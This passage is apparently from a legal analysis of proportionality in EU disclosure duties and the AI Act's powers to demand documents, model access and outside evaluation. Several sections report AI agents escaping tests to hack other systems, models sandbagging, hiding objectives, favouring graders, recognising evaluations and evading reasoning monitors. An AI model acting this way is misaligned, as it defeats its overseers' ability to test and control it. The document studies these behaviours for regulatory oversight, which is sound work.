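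Meta appealed in both cases. In the Marketplace case, it argues that the court should have assessed necessity overall and that mixed documents need a filter for personal information, according to *Case C-496/23 P* (2024) in the Official Journal of the European Union. In February 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos advised the Court of Justice to dismiss both appeals. He considers that necessity cannot depend on numbers alone and that the existing safeguards are enough, according to the Court's press release, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026). The Court had apparently not ruled by late November 2026. The Commission had already fined Meta €797.7 million in the Marketplace investigation, Cyprus Mail's *Meta slams EU's aberrant antitrust demands for data on Facebook* (2025) reported.

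### Amazon's advertising archive

Meta's documents went only to the Commission, whereas the Digital Services Act makes very large platforms publish a searchable archive of their advertisements. The archive must show each advertisement's content, who presented it, who paid for it, when it ran, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached. Each entry stays online for a year after the advertisement last appears.

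Amazon asked the General Court to suspend this duty until its case against the Act ended. The court agreed in September 2023 and the Commission appealed, as Asia Business Daily reported in *EU "Platform Giants Must Disclose Advertising Data"*. In March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice lifted the suspension. Amazon therefore had to publish the archive twenty months before the General Court decided whether the duty was lawful. A developer that contests a publication duty could also have to publish before the court rules, and winning later would not make the information secret again.

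In its November 2025 judgment, the General Court rejected Amazon's proposal to open the archive only to researchers and authorities. The archive also helps consumers learn about the advertisements that platforms show them, and lets journalists and consumer groups check whether companies promote unsuitable products to children, and a closed archive would serve those aims less well.

Amazon also argued that the archive revealed confidential information that rivals could use to copy an advertiser's strategy. The court replied that anyone can already see what an advertisement says, and that Amazon had not shown that outsiders were unable to work out the targeting. Amazon's economic study described information about an advertisement's success as "crucial", but it relied on research from 1953 and did not define success. If success meant extra sales, the Act does not require platforms to publish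 that information.

The Act also lets researchers see data that platforms do not publish. Amazon objected that researchers could request unlimited data, including confidential data. The court answered that the national regulator must make a reasoned request, and that researchers may use the data only to study risks to society in the EU and must show they can keep it secure and confidential. A platform can also ask the regulator to change a request that would seriously endanger its trade secrets. The legislature did not have to prescribe particular security measures, because it could require researchers to describe their own for each request.

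Amazon and bevh, a German e-commerce association that supported it, relied on six Charter rights in all.

| Charter right | Complaint | What the General Court held |
|---|---|---|
| Private life, including business confidentiality (Article 7) | The archive and researchers' access expose confidential information | A justified interference: publication covers a small part of the business, and researchers must protect what they receive |
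| Personal data (Article 8) | The archive names whoever pays for an advertisement | No infringement: companies have no personal data, and individuals can choose to advertise through a company |
| Expression (Article 11) | Platforms must offer recommendations that are not based on profiling, the use of personal data to predict a customer's interests | A justified interference: consumers gain a choice, and platforms may still offer profiling |
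| Business freedom (Article 16) | The duties are expensive and disruptive | A justified interference: the law is not manifestly inappropriate |
| Property (Article 17) | The duties weigh heavily on the business | No interference: administrative burdens do not take the platform away from its owner |
| Equal treatment (Article 20) | The law treats marketplaces like social networks, but spares small marketplaces and ordinary online shops | No infringement: the distinctions are not arbitrary, since large marketplaces reach more people and, unlike shops, carry other sellers' content |

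The court applied a stricter test to confidentiality than to business freedom. The interference had to be strictly necessary, and the burden could not outweigh the aim. The court also said that the state may interfere more with private life where business activities are involved. Amazon lost under this test too, partly because it proposed no alternative to giving researchers access, and its only arguments about the archive were ones the court had already rejected.

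Amazon and the Commission have both appealed. Tar (2026), in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, reported Amazon's appeal in February. The Commission's appeal is about procedure, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). Amazon had formally contested only the decision that designated its store as a very large platform, but it used that case to attack the duties that follow from designation. The Commission says the judges should not have allowed this for some of those duties. If the Commission wins, a company might have to wait for a decision enforcing a duty before it can ask the EU courts to review that duty.

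### Registers open to everyone

The Court of Justice was much stricter in *WM and Sovim* (2022), which concerned registers of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control companies. EU law required member states to keep these registers to help fight money laundering. People and organisations originally had to show a "legitimate interest" to see the information, but a 2018 amendment opened it to everyone. In Luxembourg, a beneficial owner and a company asked the register's administrator to restrict access to information about them, which it could do in exceptional cases. The administrator refused, and a Luxembourg court asked the Court of Justice whether the EU rule allowing public access was valid.

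As *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection* (Allioui, 2026) explains, the Court accepted that open access had a basis in law, respected the essence of the rights to private life and data protection, pursued an important aim and could help achieve it. But the Court considered the interference serious, because people could put the published information to other uses, and found that it went beyond what was strictly necessary. The old rule, which required a legitimate interest, was a milder alternative, and any difficulty in defining that interest did not justify giving everyone access.

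Open access also failed the balancing test. Member states could require users to register online and could exempt owners in exceptional circumstances, but the Court did not think these optional safeguards protected people well enough against abuse. It also found that the EU's principle of transparency could not by itself justify publishing data about private people, because that principle mainly concerns public institutions.

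Allioui calls the judgment a serious setback for the fight against money laundering. The Advocate General had also thought the risk of profiling was limited, since users could not search the register by a person's name and someone's investments reveal only part of their wealth. Under the Court's solution, the press and campaign groups that work on money laundering still have a legitimate interest in access, but the chance that someone with no particular reason to look will notice a suspicious connection is lost.

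On 3 September 2026 the Court applied similar reasoning to shareholders in *Jautiva*. Seventeen minority shareholders had complained to Latvia's Constitutional Court about a law that made personal data on all shareholders of public limited companies available online. According to MLex (2025), the law's three aims were a transparent business environment, fraud prevention and sanctions enforcement.

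According to the Court's press release, *EU law does not require the disclosure of information* (2026), EU law does not require the disclosure of shareholder data, and it prohibits giving everyone unconditional access to the data, even if the aim is in the general interest. Newman (2026) reports in *EU's highest court curbs unrestricted access to shareholder data* that the Court called unrestricted publication a "serious interference". IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, explains that the Latvian judges had asked specifically about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

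COBALT, the law firm that represented the shareholders, takes the judgment to mean that the state must not make public all the shareholder data it receives. COBALT is an interested party, but its reading fits the ruling, in which the Court objected to unconditional public access and did not stop Latvia from collecting the data.

### Why an authority may know more than the public

When an authority requests information for a stated purpose, a court can check whether the request fits that purpose. In Meta's case, the judges compared the search terms with the suspected infringements. Judges could not make the same check for an open register, because its users have different purposes and need not reveal them. Officials also have duties of secrecy, and a company can sue if they break them, but once data are published, anyone can copy them, combine them with other data and keep them indefinitely.

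The audience for the information also matters at the necessity stage. A duty to publish nearly always has an obvious milder alternative, which is to tell only an authority or people with a good reason to know. A duty to inform an authority has fewer alternatives, since an authority cannot verify a company's conduct from what the company chooses to show it. A state that requires publication therefore has to explain what the public can do with the information that officials cannot. The EU legislature could explain this for the advertising archive, because consumers, journalists and campaigners can act on what they find there. Its case was weaker for the ownership registers, since authorities and banks do most of the work against money laundering and others can get access by showing that they have an interest in the information.

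A demand from an authority can still be unlawful. Judges could not assess whether a request was proportionate if it had no clear purpose. A leak could also cause the same harm as publication.

### Trade secrets and personal data

The register cases depend heavily on the fact that the information described people. Article 8 of the Charter and the GDPR protect individuals' personal data, and the Court feared that strangers would build profiles of those individuals. A description of a model's training method does not raise this privacy concern.

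In *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010), the Court of Justice reviewed EU rules that required publishing the names of all farm subsidy recipients and the amounts they received. It struck the rules down for individuals but upheld them for companies, partly because companies already have to publish more about themselves. Likewise, a developer could probably rely on *WM and Sovim* against a duty to publish only to protect the people in its documents, such as engineers named in an incident report, and removing their names would usually be enough.

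The developer would have to plead business confidentiality under Article 7, as Amazon did, and bring evidence of harm. Its evidence might be stronger than Amazon's, because anyone who uses a shopping site can see its advertisements, but outsiders cannot see which sources a developer used for training or in what proportions. The General Court also gave weight to the archive's omission of the information that Amazon considered most sensitive. A duty to publish a general summary of training data resembles the archive in this respect, but a duty to publish the full list of sources and proportions would not.

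The developer could also borrow the idea of a legitimate interest and offer to show its training-data summary only to copyright holders and others with such an interest. But authors often cannot know whether they have a claim until they see which sources the developer used, and judges who allow the legislature wide discretion would probably accept that as a reason for publishing a short summary. The offer would be harder to reject if the law required a list of every work in the training data, because publishing the list would harm the developer more, and the developer could instead let authors search it for their own works.

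## The European Commission's power to demand documents and model access

The AI Act lets the European Commission question developers much as competition law let it question Meta, and it also lets the Commission test their models. Only officials and their experts see the information, so a developer cannot object, as Amazon did, that the public learns too much. The developer's best argument is that the Commission could have found out what it needed by less intrusive means.

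### From dialogue to fines

The Act allows but does not require the AI Office to start a "structured dialogue" with a developer before requesting information or access. Before an access request, the dialogue would cover the developer's internal testing and its safeguards against systemic risks. The AI Office has held similar talks with the leading developers since their duties began in 2025. The European Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its compulsory powers when they are not enough.

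Under Article 91, its mildest compulsory power, the Commission can request the technical documentation that developers must keep anyway, and any additional information "necessary" for assessing whether they comply with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In Meta's case, the General Court could judge whether a search term was necessary because the Commission had to describe the infringement it suspected. Article 91 does not require the Commission to describe a suspected infringement. If the Commission gave its purpose only as "assessing compliance", a court would have little to judge the questions against and would probably insist on a more specific purpose.

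The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which has a representative from every member state, before it evaluates a model under Article 92. It also needs one of two grounds. Article 92(1)(a) allows an evaluation to check whether the developer complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Article 92(1)(b) allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, the 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. This second ground covers only models with systemic risk, and it does not mention information gathered under Article 91.

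The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing to answer, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. The text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page caps these fines at 3% of turnover, the same as for any other breach, although Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives the maximum as 1%. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine, and the developer then has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages. On appeal, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

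Article 78 protects what developers hand over by requiring everyone involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of trade secrets, including source code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* page. The exceptions come from the EU's trade secrets directive and cover, for example, someone who reveals a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Margoni and King (2026) therefore read the Act as ranking neither transparency nor secrecy above the other. Another guide, also titled *Article 78*, explains that authorities may request only the data they need for their work, must protect it with strict cybersecurity measures and must delete it afterwards.

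### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, as The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported. A spokesman had told MLex that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

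The requests covered safety and security, and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how the makers of some of the most advanced models prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The copyright requests went to developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* counts more than 30 recipients for the copyright requests alone, so the total may be slightly higher.

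Each document was titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request and must reply only once the Commission issues a formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar practice under the AI Act, in which a company that ignores a first request receives a second and risks a fine only if it ignores that one too. Article 101 does not require the second request, but sending one helps the Commission show, at the necessity stage, that it asked informally, then formally, and threatened a fine only at the end.

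AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. By 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The August requests went mainly to companies that were not yet in such talks, and by mid-September the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office had sent the companies formal requests after finding that the documents they supplied voluntarily were insufficient.

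Article 92(1)(a) allows the Commission to evaluate a model for compliance only when information gathered under Article 91 has proved insufficient, and documents that a company volunteers do not count as gathered under Article 91. If the Commission had gone straight from the voluntary documents to a compliance evaluation, OpenAI or Anthropic could have objected that it had skipped the Article 91 stage.

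### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

Both companies could also argue that the Act does not cover these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and the agents broke out during tests. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, says the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. He sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models that nobody outside the company can buy.

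The Commission answers that the duties on providers of advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. The Act gives this reading some support. A provider must notify the Commission once it knows that it is developing a model with systemic risk, which can be months before release, and this duty would make little sense if the Act did not apply until release. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which fits a planned experiment better than an agent's escape from an experiment.

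Whether the exemption applies may also depend on whether the model is already on the EU market. The Next Web reported that one of the two OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was Sol, the company's flagship. The exemption hardly helps the developer of a model already on the EU market, because any further testing happens after release. The developer has a much stronger argument if only the company uses the model.

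In proportionality review, this dispute is about whether the demand has a basis in law. If a court held that the Act does not cover an unreleased model, the Commission's demand for access to it would fail, however serious the incident was. The Commission could reduce that risk by asking about the developer's security in general. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in the EU and must keep them secure, and a question about their test environments plausibly bears on that duty.

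### What the Commission may ask to see

The European Commission's regulation on model access, adopted in July 2026, entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Each access decision must set a deadline and can set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model responds and how many requests it can handle at once. These requirements matter because a thorough test of an AI agent can take thousands of long runs, and a slow connection could make it impossible even if the developer never formally refused access.

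Access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It may include the code, weights, infrastructure and employee-level access, and may let evaluators inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with the model. "Appropriate" is a weak limit, because handing over the weights would be an appropriate way to test almost anything about a model, even if an API would do just as well. Another paragraph refers to the elements "necessary" to achieve the objectives. A developer would have good reason to quote that wording, since it is closer to the language of proportionality review.

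The Commission can have logging of the evaluators' work turned off because a developer that could watch the tests might train its next model to pass them, or learn what the Commission suspects.

When appointing outside experts, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. It may also choose members of the Scientific Panel directly, all of whom, the Commission says, have signed a declaration of confidentiality. A developer can send reasoned comments if it thinks an expert lacks the required independence or competence, but the comments are grounds for ending the appointment only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this.

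The regulation gives the developer no similar right to comment on the level of access. The developer can argue for less intrusive access in the structured dialogue, but the AI Office can skip that dialogue. Skipping it could weaken the Commission's case in court, because the simplest way to show that it considered less intrusive options is a record of asking the developer to propose some.

Another weak point is that a developer the Commission is preparing to fine may see the case file, which can include documents from its competitors. Under the regulation, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see unredacted documents, and they may not pass on the contents. If any of them joins the accused company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer hold the documents. In exceptional cases the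 Commission may withhold a document altogether if disclosure would do more harm than good. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied a similar balancing test in 2024, when it required any disclosure of trade secrets in a competition investigation to be suitable, necessary and appropriate, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

### What each level of access reveals

A court can compare milder and harsher forms of access only if it knows what evaluators learn from each. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant something in a model and see who can find it.

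For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim of exploiting flaws in the automated graders used in its training, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only query the model through an API, and failed. The sample is small, and the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so the result does not prove that the weights made the difference.

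The UK's AI Security Institute ran a similar contest the same year on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. One group prepared five models, some of them sandbaggers, and another tried to tell which was which. Querying the models from outside failed because the sandbaggers convincingly imitated a weaker model. A little extra training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to bring out their full ability. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it could not reliably identify the sandbaggers. That limitation would matter little to a regulator that wants to know how capable a model can become.

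Extra training also shows what a thief could do with a model. Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that only 16 steps of further training could undo the best methods developers use to remove dangerous abilities from a model. A model can therefore look harmless through an API and become dangerous within minutes once someone has its weights.

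Evaluators could fine-tune a model without holding its weights. They would send their training examples to the developer, which would run the training on its own servers and let them query the result. This gives evaluators more access than an ordinary API and less than direct work on the weights, and a developer should propose it early.

Nobody seems to have run comparable experiments on access to hosting infrastructure. The case for such access rests on the summer's incidents, in which the test environments failed to contain the agents. Outsiders could not have seen that weakness by querying a released model. The developer's documents might describe the environment, but they would not be much use if the developer wrongly believed it was sealed.

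### Model access at each stage

A demand for access interferes with the developer's freedom to conduct a business and, if it covers secrets, with business confidentiality. In Amazon's case, the General Court reviewed the interference with the freedom to conduct a business very leniently and the interference with confidentiality more strictly. A developer would therefore focus its challenge on confidentiality, and on the particular access decision rather than Article 92 itself.

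Article 92 mentions APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but not weights or infrastructure. Those appear only in the implementing regulation, which the Commission may use to fill in the details of an Act but not to give itself new powers. The Commission could reply that Article 92 grants access to "the general-purpose AI model" and that the weights are the model, which seems right. The argument is weaker for the hosting infrastructure, and weakest for "all levels of access granted to employees", since employees can access many things that are not part of any model.

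The demand would respect the essence of the developer's rights, because the developer keeps its model and the evaluators must keep its secrets. The aim is also important enough to justify limiting those rights. The Commission would not have to prove that the model is dangerous, provided the risk is more than hypothetical, and after the summer it could point to agents that had broken into other companies' systems. However, it should choose the aim stated in its decision carefully, because if it demands access to check compliance with the duty to assess risks, it cannot easily defend the demand later as a search for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

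An evaluation by the AI Office can be suitable even if the office lacks the people to do it well, because a measure only has to be able to contribute to its aim and the Commission can hire experts. Before the enforcement powers took effect, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of Agence Europe. A developer would have a better objection if it had already replaced the model. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that providers can answer an incident by saying that they have shut the model down and now use a different one. If they really have, the Commission would learn little about current risks from testing the old model, though it could still find out whether the developer broke the law at the time.

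The two grounds for evaluating a model under Article 92 differ at the necessity stage. Article 92(1)(a) writes part of the necessity test into the statute by allowing an evaluation only after documents have proved insufficient. If the Commission never sent a request under Article 91, the developer wins without having to argue proportionality. Article 92(1)(b) has no such condition, so the Commission may go straight to the model when it investigates a systemic risk. The developer can still argue that documents would have been enough, because Article 52 of the EU Charter applies to the decision regardless of what Article 92 requires, and Article 78 lets authorities request only the data they need. But the Commission may reply that no document could have answered its question, without having to prove that it tried documents first.

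That reply will often be a good one. The sandbagging experiment suggests that a developer's own testers could be fooled, in which case their report would be wrong even though they wrote it honestly. Urgency may also justify skipping the documents.

OpenAI and Anthropic would first propose voluntary access as an alternative. By 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Cornelißen. A developer could ask why the Commission needs to compel access that another EU body already has. The Commission could answer that a company sets the terms of voluntary access and can withdraw it, and that the EU had tried for months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June. A court would probably ask what the Commission needed that ENISA's access didn't provide. If there was nothing, compulsion would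 be hard to defend.

### Testing a model's hacking ability

Suppose the Commission has evidence that related models have attacked outside systems, and it wants to know whether a new model could break into a well-protected company network if someone removed the model's safeguards. The table lists five ways to find out, from least to most intrusive.

| Access | What it shows | Who holds the weights | Likely outcome at the necessity stage |
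|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | The developer's own test results | The developer | Enough if the tests were thorough and the evaluators can check the records |
| Ordinary API | Whether customers can get hacking help despite the safeguards | The developer | Too little for this aim |
| API with safeguards off | What the model can do when it does not refuse | The developer | Access survives if documents are not enough |
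| Weights inspected on the developer's premises | Abilities that the model hides or gains with brief training | The developer | Access survives if there are signs that the API results are too low |
| Weights copied to the regulator | Little more than an inspection on the premises | Both | Access fails unless the developer's premises are unusable |

The ordinary API is insufficient only because the Commission chose to assess what the model is able to do. A refusal does not show whether the model has a given ability, so the evaluators need a version that does not refuse. If the Commission had instead asked whether customers can misuse the model today, an ordinary account would have been the best test, and demanding the removal of safeguards would have been excessive.

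If the safeguards are removed, anyone who stole the evaluators' login details could use the model for hacking without restrictions, at least until the developer cut off access. The model might also attack outside systems during the test, as happened in the summer. The regulation's security rules for experts protect the developer's secrets but do not mention containing the model. A developer could reasonably insist that the tests run in an isolated environment, without depriving the Commission of any information.

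The Commission would need a reason to distrust the API results before it could work on the weights directly. For example, the model might score far below an earlier version on one test, or its performance might drop when a question looks like part of a test. Without such signs, the developer can say that the experiments on sandbagging used models that researchers had trained to cheat, and that nobody has shown this model doing so. It can also offer to run extra training for the evaluators. The Commission would then have to explain what it could learn only by looking inside the model.

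Copying the weights to the regulator's computers gives the regulator very little extra information. The same evaluators can run the same tests on the developer's premises, and if they worry that the developer is watching, the Commission can order it to turn off logging. The copy also creates another place from which the model could be stolen. In the Telegram case, the European Court of Human Rights objected to a similar risk to people outside the investigation.

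Theft risk changes the balance in an unusual way, because it harms the public as well as the developer. Let *p* be the additional chance that the copy lets the evaluators find and prevent a danger they would otherwise have missed, and *q* the additional chance that someone steals the copy. If *D* is the harm from the missed danger and *T* the harm from the theft, copying makes the public safer only if

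p × D > q × T

Here the harm from a missed danger (*D*) and the harm from theft (*T*) are roughly equal, because both come from a capable hacking model in the wrong hands. Copying the model therefore benefits the public only if it raises the chance of finding the danger (*p*) more than the chance of theft (*q*). If it raises the first by one percentage point and the second by two, the public is worse off. Stressing how dangerous the model is does not help the Commission's case, because a more dangerous model would also do more harm if stolen.

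Alexy's formula leads to a similar result. If the two interests have equal abstract weight, the danger is serious (4) and the evidence for it is plausible (1/2), the numerator is 2. A court might rate API access with safeguards off as a light interference (1), inspection of the weights on the premises as moderate (2) and a copy of the weights as serious (4), which gives results of 2, 1 and 1/2. The API access is then proportionate, the inspection is a tie that leaves the choice to the authority, and the copy is disproportionate. Reliable evidence would double every result, but the copy would still only reach a tie. These grades are open to argument, and a developer whose whole business depends on one model would call the inspection serious too.

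The Commission could be justified in demanding a copy of the model if the developer kept interfering with tests on its premises, or ran the model only on servers that the evaluators could not safely use. For a demand based on interference to survive review, the Commission would need evidence of the interference and would probably have to show that a fine had not stopped it.

### Safeguards without prior approval

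Courts that reviewed surveillance insisted on procedural safeguards, and the AI Act meets most of them.

| Safeguard in the surveillance cases | Model access under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A court or independent body approves access first | No; the AI Office consults the AI Board, but the Commission decides |
| Clear grounds for each measure | Yes; the request states its legal basis, purpose and reasons |
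| Limits on sharing and use | Yes; confidentiality, with narrow exceptions |
| Destruction of the material | Yes; authorities must delete data they no longer need |
| Independent supervision while it happens | Not required |
| Effective review afterwards | Yes, in the EU courts |

The most striking difference is that the Commission does not need independent approval. In the phone data cases, the Court of Justice held that even a prosecutor was too close to the investigation to give such approval, and the Commission is much closer to its own investigations. The AI Board does not provide an equivalent check, because it consists of governments' representatives and the Commission need not follow its advice.

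Still, the Court would probably not require a judge's approval for access to a model. It has accepted inspections of company offices and seizures of business emails without prior approval, as long as judges can review them effectively afterwards. Access to phone records also differs from access to a model because it reveals the lives of people who do not know that the police are looking. A developer knows about a demand from the day it arrives, because it has to provide the access itself.

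Later review has a weakness, which the Court recognised in the Estonian case, because the authority has already seen the material by then. A judgment cannot make evaluators forget how a training method works. The developer is protected by the time between the decision and the deadline, when it can ask the General Court to suspend the demand. Filing a case does not automatically suspend an obligation, as Amazon found with its advertising archive. The deadline therefore provides much of the protection that prior approval provides in surveillance law. The regulation requires the Commission to consider all the interests concerned when it sets a time limit, and lets it grant extensions. If the Commission gave a developer two days to open its weights when there was no emergency, a court could find the decision disproportionate for that reason alone.

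Supervision during the evaluation is the safeguard most clearly missing. Once the developer has turned off its logs, it cannot show that an evaluator looked at something outside the scope of the decision, and the regulation does not oblige the Commission to keep its own log. In *Deutsche Bahn*, the company won partly because it could show which documents the inspectors had taken. A neutral third party could keep a log sealed until a dispute arises, which would hide the tests from the developer while preserving the evidence. Because this would not hinder the evaluation, a court could treat it as the milder alternative that the Commission should have chosen.

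All of this assumes that the evaluators see only the company's own material. If they could also see users' conversations with the model, the people affected would not know about it and could not go to court in time, so the argument for requiring an independent body's approval beforehand would be much stronger.

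## Compulsory evaluation by outside experts

The Commission can evaluate only a few models itself, so the AI Act leaves most of the testing to developers. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers of the most capable models must also let outside evaluators do some of it. This duty is milder than a Commission evaluation because the developer chooses the evaluators and agrees terms with them. Outside evaluation still costs money, can delay a release and gives outsiders access to a model that competitors have not seen.

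### What Article 55 and the Code require

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (artificialintelligenceact.eu) and to use the results to find and reduce systemic risks. The article does not mention outside evaluators. The Act's preamble mentions both internal and independent external testing, as appropriate, but requires neither.

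The detail comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts drafted its safety chapter at the Commission's request. Developers may sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, although following it does not conclusively prove that they do. A developer that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

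This leaves a gap in the Commission's case when a court looks for a basis in law. If the Commission fined a developer merely for having no outside evaluators, the developer could reply that Article 55 does not require any. The Commission would then have to show that the developer's own tests fell short of the state of the art, which will become easier as more developers use outside evaluators.

Before release, the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. It names four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must repeat the assessment if something undermines their reasons for accepting the risks, and normally every six months for their most capable models. The evaluators must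 agree to protect commercial secrets, and the developer must give them adequate access and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. The full chapter is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

The Code makes two exceptions. A developer needs no outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

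After release, the developer must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, unless the first exception applies. It must not train its models on their tests without permission, and it normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

Under the Code's own proportionality principle, the degree of scrutiny should match the systemic risk, and developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Smaller companies may report in less detail and ask the AI Office for help. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal study the Commission published in October 2026, uses the EU principle of proportionality to interpret another part of the Code. A developer could ask for the measures on evaluators to be read the same way. But the Code also invokes the precautionary principle, which the Commission could cite in response.

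### How weak a test may be

Outside evaluators have made important findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning continues. In May 2026, the nonprofit AI evaluator METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of AI automating AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with the updated review.

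Tests have also missed a great deal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator, so it has an interest in wider access, but the timing supports its argument. The Code requires developers to run lighter tests during development, but not to involve outsiders in them.

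Models can also recognise tests. According to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report OpenAI released with the model in November 2026, the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*. OpenAI reported that the model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but if a model knows that the workplace is simulated, nobody can be sure how much of that improvement will last in real use.

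A calculation shows how much worse a test can get before it becomes useless. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models have a dangerous tendency and the test wrongly flags 10% of the 900 harmless ones, so 810 harmless models pass. The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them.

| Share of dangerous models the test flags | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Danger among models that pass |
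|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 850 | 4.7% |
| 20% | 80 | 890 | 9.0% |
| 10% | 90 | 900 | 10% |

Without a test, the chance that a model is dangerous is 10%. If the model passes a good test, the chance falls by more than half, and if it passes a poor one, by one percentage point. In the last row, a pass gives no information because the test flags dangerous and harmless models equally often. The measure would fail the suitability stage only in that case, and even data retention passed that stage in *Digital Rights Ireland*.

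A court would also have reason to accept imperfect tests because a model that gives real help with a weapon during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. Recognising tests mainly makes passes less reliable. A weak test could do harm if a developer treated a pass as proof of safety and released a model it would otherwise have held back. The Code reduces this danger by requiring a safety margin for tests that may understate what a model can do, and methods that make it harder for models to deceive evaluators. Weak tests therefore count against the duty mostly at the balancing stage.

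### METR at Anthropic

A developer's best argument at the necessity stage is that companies already let evaluators in voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices, using its equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions.

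METR's work at Anthropic shows that outside experts can reveal information missing from a developer's public reports. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report expressed less certainty, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the figure was to two.

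Outside experts may see evidence that they cannot publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important gaps. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, based on an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

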